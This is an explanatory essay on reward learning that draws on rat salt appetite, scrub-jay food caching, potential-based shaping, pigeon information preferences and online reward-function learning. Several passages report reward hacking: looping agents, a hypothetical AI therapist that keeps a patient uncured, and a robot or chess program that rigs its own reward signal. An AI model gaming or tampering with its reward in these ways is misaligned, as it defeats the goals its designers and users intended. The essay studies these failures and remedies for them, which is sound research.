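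- The steering subsystem rewards the cortex for sending a special signal whenever the rat tastes salt, and the cortex then also sends the signal when it expects salt. But the cortex could learn to send it whenever the body lacks salt, whether or not any is coming.
- A separate group of neurons learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before the taste of salt, using the taste buds to check its predictions. These neurons then respond to the same patterns when the rat only expects salt.

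Byrnes's current account develops the last of these ideas. During training, the neurons learn that the lever precedes salt. While the rat has enough sodium, the steering subsystem responds to their prediction with a negative signal. After the injections, the neurons make the same prediction, but the steering subsystem also receives signals of sodium deficiency and responds positively. The rat then does what it was thinking of doing, such as approaching the lever.

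Readers of an earlier version objected that if the thought of salt were itself rewarding, a salt-depleted rat could sit still and imagine salt all day. Byrnes accepted the objection and proposed that the reward depends on changes in the rat's expectation of salt. When the rat begins to expect salt, it receives a positive signal, but if it stops expecting salt without having eaten any, it receives an equal negative one, so imagining salt brings no net reward.

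### Whether ordinary planning would be enough

In the same discussion, one reader argued that ordinary model-based reinforcement learning could probably solve a simple version of the task. While the program had enough salt, it would learn that pressing a lever produces salt water. Once it lacked salt, salt water would have a positive reward, so its planner would calculate that it should press the lever.

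Byrnes replied that the planner would have no basis for giving salt water a positive reward. A program that learns to play a video game receives rewards but usually can't read the code that calculates them. Similarly, a planner that has never been deprived of salt has no record of how rewarding salt water is in that condition. It might assume deprivation makes no difference, or it might explore, but it would not go straight for the salt as the rats did.

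The reader answered that most model-based methods assume the planner can calculate the reward in any imagined state, and that this ability may let rats solve the problem. The reader and Byrnes agreed that a planner without it would fail. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, has this ability because it can use the rules to check whether an imagined position is a win. Its successor MuZero lacks it and has to learn to predict rewards from those it has already received.

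Which kind of program the rat's brain resembles is still in dispute. Byrnes doubts that a brain could run its whole reward system on an imagined situation, because real rewards depend on hormones, pain receptors and large networks of neurons. The steering subsystem he proposes also evaluates things that have not happened yet, but it receives only predictions about the imagined situation. He thinks there are hundreds of these predictions, each for a specific bodily event such as an imminent taste of salt, along with a general estimate of how good the plan is. A planner with full access to its reward function should be able to revalue any outcome it can foresee, while a rat with the brain Byrnes describes should sometimes fail to do so.

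### Experiments that separate the explanations

Rats do sometimes fail to adjust to a new bodily need. Byrnes describes an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more often. Robinson and Berridge mention similar failures with salt, so rats having an inborn response to salt and none to sugar water does not fully explain the difference between the experiments.

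Byrnes explains the difference mainly by timing. In the salt experiment, the lever appeared for eight seconds and the salt arrived immediately afterwards. In the other experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before it could drink. Byrnes proposes that predictions of specific bodily events, such as tasting salt, weaken quickly as the delay grows, while a general estimate of how good an action is can cover outcomes much further in the future. That estimate comes from past experience, so it doesn't adjust to a new need.

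Balleine's first study, from 1992, supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but did not then open the flap. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. The smell of food behind the flap could also explain this, but according to Byrnes, a more systematic study in 1995 confirmed that experience in the new state matters more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes concedes that he oversimplified, because some bodily predictions in humans seem to reach further ahead.

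A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas is harder to reconcile with the idea that rats plan with full access to their rewards. It used a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the door to the plain water. The experimenters then gave the rats a salt deficiency, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. A rat planning to get salt should have pressed only if the lever had opened the door to the salt water, but both groups pressed equally often. Rats that had tasted more salt during training also pressed more. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, that this left them generally motivated, and that they pressed the lever because it was the obvious thing to act on.

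Failures like these don't completely rule out a planner, because its prediction of the outcome might be wrong. Thirsty rats do immediately favour a lever that delivers sugar water if the sugar is dilute enough. Dickinson and Balleine attribute this to weak sugar water tasting like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. A planner might fail to recognize strong sugar water as a source of water and so undervalue it, even if it could evaluate any outcome it predicted.

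Byrnes also allows that the rats in the salt experiment may have learned the value of salt earlier in life, though he considers this less likely. They could have been slightly short of sodium now and then, and their food probably tasted a little salty, so they might have generalized from those meals to the strong solution. One could test this possibility by giving some young rats mild sodium deficiencies and keeping the levels of others as steady as possible. If earlier experience explains the result, the first group should respond more strongly to the lever. One could test his explanation based on timing by lengthening the gap between the lever and the salt, which should weaken the response even in rats that remember what the lever predicts.

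Measurements of brain activity have so far been harder to interpret. Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the deficiency together increased a marker of neural activity in parts of the brain's reward circuitry more than the deficiency alone did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models how the taste of salt and the need for it interact, using a reinforcement learning agent with a drive that tracks how far the body is from balance. All of the explanations above predict some effect of bodily state, so finding such an effect does little to decide between them.

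Dopamine may not be essential for salt appetite in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward circuitry where many researchers would expect it to matter. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the response of dopamine neurons to salt depends on the animal's sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the appetite for salt. A more informative experiment would compare the activity of neurons that predict the taste of salt before and after a rat's first sodium deficiency. If Byrnes is right, their response to the lever should stay the same while the response of the hypothalamus or brainstem changes from negative to positive.

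## Food stored now and eaten later

The rats in the salt experiment wanted salt as soon as their bodies lacked it. A jay that buries an acorn in autumn doesn't need the food yet. An agent could count such an acorn as a reward when it finds, stores or eats it, and the choice affects what the agent learns to do.

### When an acorn counts

Burying the acorn has only instrumental value, so its worth depends on the later meal. Suppose that the meal is worth 10, that the jay has a 0.8 probability of finding the acorn again, and that it eats the acorn five steps after burying it. With a discount factor of 0.9, burying the acorn is worth

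$$0.9^5 \times 0.8 \times 10 \approx 4.72.$$

The recovery probability of 0.8 is realistic for wild birds. In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) put the probability that nutcrackers and jays recover their own stores at 50% to 99%.

If the jay is nearly full and eating the acorn now would be worth only 2, the jay should bury it, so finding the acorn is worth 4.72. If the jay is hungry and eating the acorn now would be worth 8, the jay should eat it, so finding the acorn is worth 8. An agent that treated finding, burying and eating as three separate rewards would count one meal three times.

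Counting only the meal gives the right total, but the reward comes long after the burial that made it possible, which makes learning slow. An engineer might therefore pay a simulated jay 4.72 for each burial, since that is what a burial is worth. But the simulated jay could then bury an acorn, dig it up and bury it again. If each round takes two steps, the payments over an endless future add up to

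$$\frac{4.72}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 24.9.$$

If the agent instead buried a new acorn every six steps and went back for each one on time, it would be rewarded for both burying and eating, for a total of about 20.2. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep burying the same acorn and never eat.

Programs have learned loops of this kind. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without reaching it. In a boat-racing game, a program that received points for hitting targets along the course learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the lap.

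### Credit that the agent has to pay back

The simulated jay can exploit the payment because digging up the acorn costs it nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to set the right charge. Adding rewards for progress is known as *reward shaping*, and their version gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

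$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let the potential be 0 when no acorn is in the ground and 5.25 just after a burial, which is the acorn's value once one of the five steps has passed. Burying the acorn then gives a reward of 0.9 × 5.25, or 4.72, as before. Digging it up at the next step gives a penalty of 5.25. Because this penalty comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9 × 5.25, which is also 4.72, so burying the acorn and digging it up gives a total reward of zero.

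If the jay leaves the acorn alone, the potential rises as the meal gets closer, to 5.83, 6.48, 7.20 and finally 8. Each rise exactly offsets the discounting, so waiting gives no reward either. When the jay searches for the acorn, the potential returns to 0, which subtracts 8 from the reward. The net reward is therefore 2 if the jay finds the acorn and −8 if it doesn't, which averages to zero with a 0.8 probability of success. The jay already received the expected value of the meal when it buried the acorn, so the final reward only corrects for the outcome of the search.

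The method works for any potentials that stay within fixed limits. Over the whole future, the additional rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[\,\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\,] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every later state is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so only the potential of the starting state remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so shaping shifts the total of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if the potentials are poor guesses, although poor guesses may slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus on moves changes the best policy in some environment.

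If a simulation stops at a fixed time, its final state must have a potential of 0. Otherwise, the agent can keep the credit for acorns it buried just before the end.

### What scrub jays remember about their stores

No engineer sets a live jay's potentials, but if the jay treats stored food as a means to a meal, its interest in a store should change when the food goes bad. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, tested this with peanuts, which keep, and waxworms, which the birds prefer but which rot.

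*Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) describes an experiment in which jays stored worms and peanuts. Each bird had two ice-cube trays, one of them covered. It stored one food in the open tray, waited 120 hours and stored the other food in the other tray. Four hours later, it could search both trays. The worms were therefore either 4 or 124 hours old, depending on which food came first. During training, the birds found that worms were still good after 4 hours and rotten after 124. For the test, the experimenters emptied the trays so that the birds could not smell the food. The jays searched for worms after the short delay and for peanuts after the long one. Another group of birds had only ever found fresh worms, and *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory for time, reports that they searched for worms after both delays.

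When a jay stored a worm, it could not know how long it would be away. When it searched, it therefore had to work out the worm's current value from its memory of what it had stored, where, and how long ago.

Some critics suggested that the jays just remember worms better than peanuts at first, and that this memory fades. In that case, jays should search at random after a long delay. Worsfold and colleagues tested this by adding two trays in which the birds could never store anything. They used delays of 4 and 76 hours, and only four of their 11 birds completed both tests. After the short delay, all four went to the worm tray first, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. After the long delay, only one of the four went first to the tray with the lasting food (pine nuts), which is no better than chance. Overall, searches shifted from worms to nuts as expected, but the shift was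 not statistically significant. An experiment by de Kort and colleagues answers the critics better. *Why might animals remember?* reports that their jays learned to look for worms after a long delay but not after a short one, which a fading memory can't explain.

### Storing for tomorrow's hunger

A bird can remember what it stored without having used foresight when storing it. Raby and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, tested for this foresight. Their birds spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they got none. One evening, the birds unexpectedly could store pine nuts in both rooms, and they stored more in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, each room offered a different breakfast, and the birds tended to store in each room the food that breakfast there would not include.

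The birds might still have been acting on what they wanted that evening. *Western scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of their current motivational state* (Correia and colleagues, 2007) separated present from future wants. A bird that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but still wants others. The experimenters fed some jays one of two foods before letting them store, and the other before letting them recover their stores. These birds at first stored the food they wanted at the time, but after some experience they shifted towards the food they had just eaten, which they would want later.

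One interpretation is that the jays imagine the next morning, an ability psychologists call *mental time travel*. A simpler account is that a jay that digs up a pine nut when it wants pine nuts remembers storing it, and the reward makes it more likely to store pine nuts next time. On this account, the jay can learn despite the long delay because the memory of storing the nut becomes active just as the reward arrives. The mice that associated Kool-Aid with their nausea bridged a delay in a similar way, when the illness reactivated the neurons for the flavour.

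Brea, Clayton and a third colleague turned both accounts into computer models and compared them with the results of 28 published experiments, many of which Clayton had run. In the simpler model, a simulated bird has a level of hunger for each food, a memory of what it stored where and when, and adjustable preferences for storing each food in each place. Finding good food strengthens the preference that led to storing it, while finding rotten food or an empty tray weakens it. In one experiment with real birds, researchers moved the birds' worms from tray A to tray B, and after two such trials the birds preferred to store in tray B. The simpler model reproduces this preference without any planning for the future.

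The first rule alone does not explain the breakfast experiment, because the birds had no chance to recover stored food during training. Brea and colleagues therefore added a second rule, under which the storage places around a hungry bird gradually become more attractive for the food it is hungry for. Under this rule, a bird that goes hungry in one room every other morning comes to favour storing food there.

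The rival model, which replays remembered sequences of events before deciding where to store food, fitted the data no better than the simpler model. With as many simulated birds as real ones, the simpler model reproduced the statistical significance of the main results in 48% to 55% of cases. With ten times as many birds, it did so in 85% to 90%. Many of the original experiments were therefore so small that they could easily have missed a true effect. Brea and colleagues suggest this is why a later attempt to repeat the breakfast experiment with six Canada jays failed.

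The comparison shows that jays could do all of this without mental time travel, but it does not show that they do. Brea and colleagues tested only one version of planning. They also fitted the models to each experiment separately, because a single set of parameters could not account for the differences between experiments. The second rule also seems tailored to the results it explains. Brea and colleagues propose a new experiment that should distinguish the two models.

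Jays also seem to store food for its own sake. Worsfold and colleagues describe them as compulsive storers and cite evidence that they keep storing even when they never get anything back. The simulations of Brea and colleagues include stones, so their model needs a preference for storing stones but none for eating them. A bird with an inborn urge to store doesn't need to foresee winter, but it could in principle get stuck in the loop of burying and unpacking. An urge that weakens with each item stored would limit this. Brea and colleagues tested a model with such an urge on five experiments about hunger for specific foods. It fitted one better than the model in which storing depends on hunger, and two worse.

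### Raccoons that held on to their coins

The psychologists Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertisements. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes a case in which the means of getting food displaced the goal of getting it. They taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box in exchange for food, but the raccoon had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box, sometimes for minutes. The habit got worse with time, even though it delayed the food or prevented the raccoon from getting it.

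The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards an animal's inborn ways of handling food. This would explain why the raccoon rubbed and dipped the coins, as raccoons do with food. Valuing the coins for their own sake would explain only why it held on to them. The salt-deprived rats described in the previous section similarly nibbled a metal lever. Both animals treated an object that came before food or salt as if it were edible, but only the raccoon lost meals as a result.

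### How a means becomes an end

Experimenters can test whether an animal values a stimulus for its own sake by making the food that follows it worthless to the animal. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) relies on such an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then used lithium to give the rats an aversion to the sugar water. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. The rats pressed the lever, which they should not have done if they wanted the cue only because sugar water had followed it.

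The cue had become a secondary reinforcer. Rigoli calls this process *conditioned reinforcement* and argues that it adds new ends to an animal's reward function. It can also happen when a cue predicts another cue instead of food. In an experiment by Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food and later that a tone came before the light. When the food lost its value, they stopped reacting to the light as a signal of food but continued to react to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the light is partly a means and partly an end, while the tone has become independent of the food. Nobody has yet tested whether animals would work for the tone after the food has lost its value.

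Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured this process because planning takes a lot of computation. A chess player can't follow every line of play to the end, and a hunter probably can't think through every way a hunt could go. If money leads to good things in most situations, an agent can avoid a lot of calculation by seeking money without working out each time what it will buy. The shortcut fails when the means no longer leads to the end. Acquired rewards fade once the original reward stops following them. But reactions to a cue that have faded in one place can return in another, and researchers have not established whether acquired rewards do the same.

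People may also adopt ends from others without receiving any reward themselves. Rigoli calls this *imitative incentive learning*, and the best evidence for it comes from an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve their performance, but after they watched other children receive discs, it improved their performance on a new task. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become ends in themselves, because the children had never exchanged them for anything. But a child who sees others collecting discs might also guess that the discs will be useful later, in which case they would still be a means.

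### How a slight confusion ruins a policy

Treating a means as an end can lead to the worst possible result, even though an agent that values the means will at least pursue it. Marklund and colleagues give a simple example. The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1, and then a *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large number $M$. After that it returns to the common state. It can also stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. Success is the average reward per step, without discounting.

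Suppose $M$ is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 1/100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst strategy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

The value of the instrumental goal is very different from its reward. An agent that starts there instead of in the common state will collect 99 within two steps, about 97 more than the 1.94 that two average steps earn. Now suppose the agent learns from a proxy reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value.

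| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

The proxy reward is still far higher for the terminal goal than for the instrumental one. But a full cycle now averages (1.9 + 100)/102, or about 1.0 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 1.9 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step. With these numbers, any share of value above about 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the share, the agent gets stuck if the terminal reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough.

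They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't visit highly rewarding states often, and it can easily stay in or return to states with high value but poor reward. Stored food can meet both conditions, because a jay can eat an acorn only once but can bury it many times.

A proxy of this kind can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. In a common method, a person repeatedly picks the better of two short sequences of behaviour, and the program looks for rewards that would explain the choices. But people also consider where a sequence is heading. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single moves in this way, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. In their example, the agent then gets stuck whenever $M$ is above about 1.01, which covers almost every case where the terminal goal is worth reaching.

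Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a program with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to value short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion. It might keep producing these periods and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would bring it no more reward. But their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real cases.

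The value function is harmless if the agent receives it as a potential, as in the shaping method of Ng and colleagues, because the agent then gets credit only when the value changes. An agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would receive only the true reward of −1. This works only if the credit is calculated exactly. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied a related reward, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one. In theory this reward preserves the best policy, but agents did poorly in their tests when the learned version was only approximate.

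Another remedy is to change how the program interprets people's choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method, developed by Van Roy and Marklund, that scores each sequence by the rewards along the way plus the value of its final state. The program learns rewards and values as separate functions, so when a person prefers a robot that moves towards a treasure, the program can treat that preference as evidence about value without treating every step towards the treasure as a reward.

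## Coloured signals that say which task pays

A task cue only indicates which action will be rewarded, whereas a buried acorn helps produce the later meal. Suppose an agent faces two levers. On each trial, one lever, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. A lamp shines green when the left lever gives the reward and red when the right one does. An agent that can't see the lamp averages 0.5 per trial, while an agent that follows it averages 1.

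### What the lamp is worth

The *value of information* is the most an agent can earn on average with a signal, minus the most it can earn without it. For a signal $z$, an action $a$ and a reward $r$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}(r \mid a, z)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(r \mid a).$$

In the first term, the agent sees the signal and picks the best action for it, while in the second it must pick one action for all trials. The lamp is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per trial. If it showed the right colour only 80% of the time, it would be worth 0.3. The lamp is also worth less to an agent that already knows more. If the left lever gave the reward on 90% of trials, an agent could get 0.9 by always pressing it, and even a perfect lamp would add only 0.1.

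A simple reinforcement learning program doesn't calculate any of this. It learns that a trial with a green or red lamp is worth 1 and a trial with a dark lamp is worth 0.5. Both estimates are correct as long as the lamp works normally. Suppose the program gets a switch that sets the lamp's colour without changing the levers. According to its estimates, it should turn a dark lamp green and press the left lever, but doing so will still win only half the time.

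The switch can also make the agent worse off. If a rewarded press gives 2 on the left lever and 1 on the right, an agent that follows the lamp earns 1.5 on average. Because green has always come before the larger reward, an agent with a switch may set the lamp to green on every trial. It then presses the left lever every time and earns 1 on average, which it could have earned without the lamp.

### Testing a signal by producing it

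An agent can discover this mistake by comparing how often it succeeds after the signal occurs naturally with how often it succeeds after producing the signal itself. In the notation for interventions, it compares

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{green}) \quad \text{with} \quad P(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{green})).$$

For the lamp, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0.5, just as for the green panel in the maze.

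The test can be short. If green has always come before a win, a single loss after the agent sets the lamp to green is enough to reveal the difference. The agent needs two trials on average to get that loss, and each trial lowers its expected reward by 0.5 because it gives up the real signal. An unreliable lamp would require more trials. The agent also has to use the switch at random times. If it switched on green only after hearing the left lever click into place, green would still come before a win every time.

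An agent can't produce some signals, such as dark clouds before rain, but it can still check whether they benefit it if it takes no action. This test distinguishes a cue from something with terminal value, such as sugar in the blood, but not from a means, such as a buried acorn.

The test can also mislead when producing the signal changes the task. The switch might be wired to the levers, or an experimenter might see the green lamp and put the reward on the left lever. The agent would then get the reward every time after setting the lamp to green, just as it does when green occurs naturally. It would be right to conclude that setting the lamp to green makes the left lever give a reward, but wrong to conclude that green light is good in itself. It could tell the difference by setting the lamp to green without pulling a lever.

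An agent that has not yet learned to follow the lamp can also get a misleading result. It wins half the time no matter who sets the colour, so the lamp seems irrelevant.

### Discriminative stimuli and reinforcers

Behavioural psychologists would call the green lamp a *discriminative stimulus*, a stimulus whose presence indicates that a particular action will be rewarded. The lamp influences which lever the animal chooses. The food that follows the press is a *reinforcer*, an event that makes the animal more likely to repeat the action it follows.

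An experimenter can test whether the lamp is also a reinforcer by letting the rat turn it on. A rat that presses left under a green lamp but makes no effort to turn it on treats the lamp only as a discriminative stimulus. If the rat learns a new action because that action turns on the lamp, the lamp is also a secondary reinforcer.

An animal may work to see a real signal simply because it wants to use it. To find out whether the signal attracts the animal for some other reason, experimenters have to make the signal useless.

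### Animals that choose information they cannot use

*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) describes an experiment in which macaque monkeys chose between three coloured targets by looking at them. Each choice led to a cue and then to a large or small drink of water. After one target, the shape of the cue always indicated the size of the drink. After another it did so half the time, and after the third it never did. The choice didn't affect how much water the monkeys got, but they strongly preferred the always informative target to the sometimes informative one, and preferred that one to the uninformative target.

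*A neural network for information seeking* (2019) found that monkeys also looked more at objects whose uncertain outcome they were about to learn. But they looked more at objects that predicted more juice too, so gaze alone does not distinguish interest in information from interest in the reward.

McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* that people and other animals tend to prefer the informative option when both options offer the same chance of reward. Their choices are harder to predict when the informative option offers a lower chance of reward. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (2016) describes the usual experiment. If a pigeon chooses the left key, it sees a red light 20% of the time and always gets food ten seconds later. The other 80% of the time it sees a blue light and gets nothing. If it chooses the right key, it sees a green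 or yellow light, and it gets food half the time after either colour.

Pigeons often prefer the left key, even though the right one gives 2.5 times as much food. The birds in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017) got an average of 51.2 food rewards over five sessions when lights signalled the outcome and 91.5 when they did not. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* (2024) lists similar results for starlings, macaques, rats and human gamblers, though rats show the preference only sometimes, according to *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (2023).

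Once a pigeon has chosen a key, nothing it does can change whether food arrives. The value of the information is therefore zero, yet the pigeon gives up 0.3 of a food reward per choice to get it.

### Whether the information itself is rewarding

The interpretation that animals find information rewarding in itself fits the monkeys' choices but explains the pigeons' less well. A blue light predicts no food as reliably as a red light predicts food, so the two should be equally attractive. Yet *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* reports that most explanations assume that the birds ignore the signal for no food. They would then compare the red light, which food always follows, with the green and yellow lights, which food follows half the time. That comparison favours the left key because it leaves out how rarely the red light appears. On this account, the red light attracts the pigeon as a secondary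 reinforcer, not for the information it carries.

But ignoring bad news can't be the whole explanation. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (2021) describes an experiment in which some pigeons preferred an option that signalled food half the time and no food the other half to one that always signalled food. The food signal was always followed by food in both options, so a bird that ignored the no-food signal should have had no preference.

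Good news might be worth more when it is unexpected. In *The value of what's to come* (2020), people waiting up to 40 seconds to see whether they would get a rewarding picture could choose "Find out now" or "Keep it secret". They preferred to find out in advance, which the study attributes to *savouring*, the pleasure of looking forward to a reward. In this theory, a pleasant surprise strengthens the savouring. A signal for food that the pigeon expected anyway is no surprise, which could explain why some birds preferred the gamble.

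The 2016 paper on savouring reports that a model of this kind also accounts for the monkeys' choices, so those choices don't show that monkeys value information for its own sake. Varying the wait before the reward can separate the two explanations. Savouring takes time, so the preference should be weak when the reward follows almost immediately, whereas a pure interest in information gives no obvious reason for the preference to depend on the wait.

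The preference could be useful outside the laboratory, where a bird can leave once it learns that no food is coming. Suppose that choosing a key takes one second and that the pigeon could choose again as soon as it saw the blue light. The left key would then take 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 seconds per choice on average and provide 0.067 food rewards per second. The right key would take 11 seconds and provide 0.045 per second. In the experiment, the pigeon has to wait ten seconds whatever it sees, so the left key provides only 0.018 per second. An attraction to informative signals could therefore help an animal find food in nature but lead it to get less food in the experiment, much as a taste for sweetness leads animals to drink saccharin.

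### Praise as a message about the right action

Praise can be a task cue too, since it can indicate which action was right. But a learner might also want praise or treats for their own sake and try to get as much as possible. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated whether people's teaching suits a learner that treats rewards as information or one that tries to maximise them.

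In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers then looked for loops in which a dog could gain more than it lost. For example, if a treat counts as +1 and a scolding as −0.5, a dog that gets a treat for each step towards the house and a scolding for each step back gains 0.5 every time it goes back and forth. Entering the house would end these gains. Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one such loop.

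The loops cause no trouble for a learner that treats feedback as communication. It considers the routes that the teacher might want and updates their probabilities after each response. Suppose it assumes that teachers praise right moves 90% of the time and wrong moves 10% of the time, and starts with even odds that a move is right. One instance of praise raises the odds to 9 to 1, and a second raises them to 81 to 1. The learner would learn almost nothing from a third, so it has no reason to go back for more. However, it must know from the start that praise means approval. The problem is harder if it also has to work out what the feedback means.

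In later experiments, people taught programs that actually learned from their feedback. The programs that treated the feedback as communication learned the whole task. Those that tried to maximise it generally learned to stay on the path, but often walked back and forth along it instead of entering the house. The teachers did not reduce the rewards along the path in response. In one version, they gave slightly more reward to programs that could plan ahead, which were better at exploiting the loops.

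Every one of these programs eventually learned the task when simulated teachers gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path and punished steps into the garden or backwards. A teacher could also remove the loops with the shaping method of Ng and colleagues.

The evidence that people avoid teaching through incentives is stronger than the evidence for exactly what they are communicating. Ho and colleagues found two large groups among the teachers in the first experiment. One group of 15 rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as expected. The other group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which neither of the researchers' two hypotheses had predicted. Teachers also gave smaller rewards over time. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven simulated days, the average reward for the longest loop was no longer distinguishable from zero. Feedback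 was also the virtual dogs' only incentive, while a real dog might get tired of pacing or want to go inside.

People seem to think of punishment in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same message.

### When the signal decides what counts

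The lamp's colour doesn't affect which lever gives a reward. But some programs use signals such as human answers to learn what to count as a reward, and they act while they are still learning. For such a program, changing the signal changes the goal it pursues. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse when a program has a reason to change the signal.

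Armstrong introduced the problem in a pair of essays about a household robot that does not know whether its task is to cook or to wash. There are two pizzas to cook in one room and a patch of mud to wash in another. The robot gains 1 for cooking both pizzas if its task is cooking, or 0.5 for washing the mud if its task is washing, and it loses 0.05 for each turn before it switches off. In the first version, the robot starts out thinking both tasks are equally likely and can "learn" its task by pushing one of two levers.

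The robot calculates that its best plan is to cook the pizzas and then go and push the cooking lever. By its calculation, this plan scores 1 for the pizzas minus 0.2 for four turns, or 0.8. Switching off right after cooking would score only 0.45, because the robot would still be unsure of its task and would count the pizzas at half their value. But the trip to the lever does no useful work, and it leaves the robot 0.15 worse off whether its task is cooking or washing.

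### Riggable and influenceable learning

A *learning process*, in this theory, is a rule that takes the history $h$ of what the robot has done and observed and gives a probability to each possible reward function. The process is *riggable* if the robot's choice of policy can change the reward function that it should expect to end up with. With only two tasks, a process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards,

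$$\mathbb{E}[\,P(\text{cook} \mid h) \mid \pi\,] \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi.$$

The levers make the process riggable because the expected probability of cooking is 1 if the robot goes to one lever and 0 if it goes to the other.

Now suppose that the robot has to ask its owner, who has already decided and is equally likely to want either task. If the robot asks, it will become certain of cooking half the time and of washing the other half, so the expected probability of cooking is 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 if it doesn't ask, so the robot can't push the result in either direction.

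This process also meets a stronger condition. It is *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the robot doesn't control. In symbols, if $\mu$ stands for a way the world might be,

$$P(\text{cook} \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(\text{cook} \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The robot's experience changes how likely it considers each possible world, but each world's task is fixed in advance. A process that doesn't meet this condition is *influenceable*.

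An unriggable process can still be influenceable. *Reward function learning*, the second of Armstrong's essays, adds an infant who answers at random, and the robot accepts the first answer it gets from either the owner or the infant. Each is equally likely to answer "cook" or "wash", so the process is unriggable. But in a world where the owner would answer "cook" and the infant "wash", the robot's task depends on whom it asks, so the world alone doesn't determine the task.

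Such a process can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss and is meant to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can arrange to receive the opposite reward function while still playing the side the coin assigns. The process is unriggable, because the program has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it swaps. But the program can expect more reward if it swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

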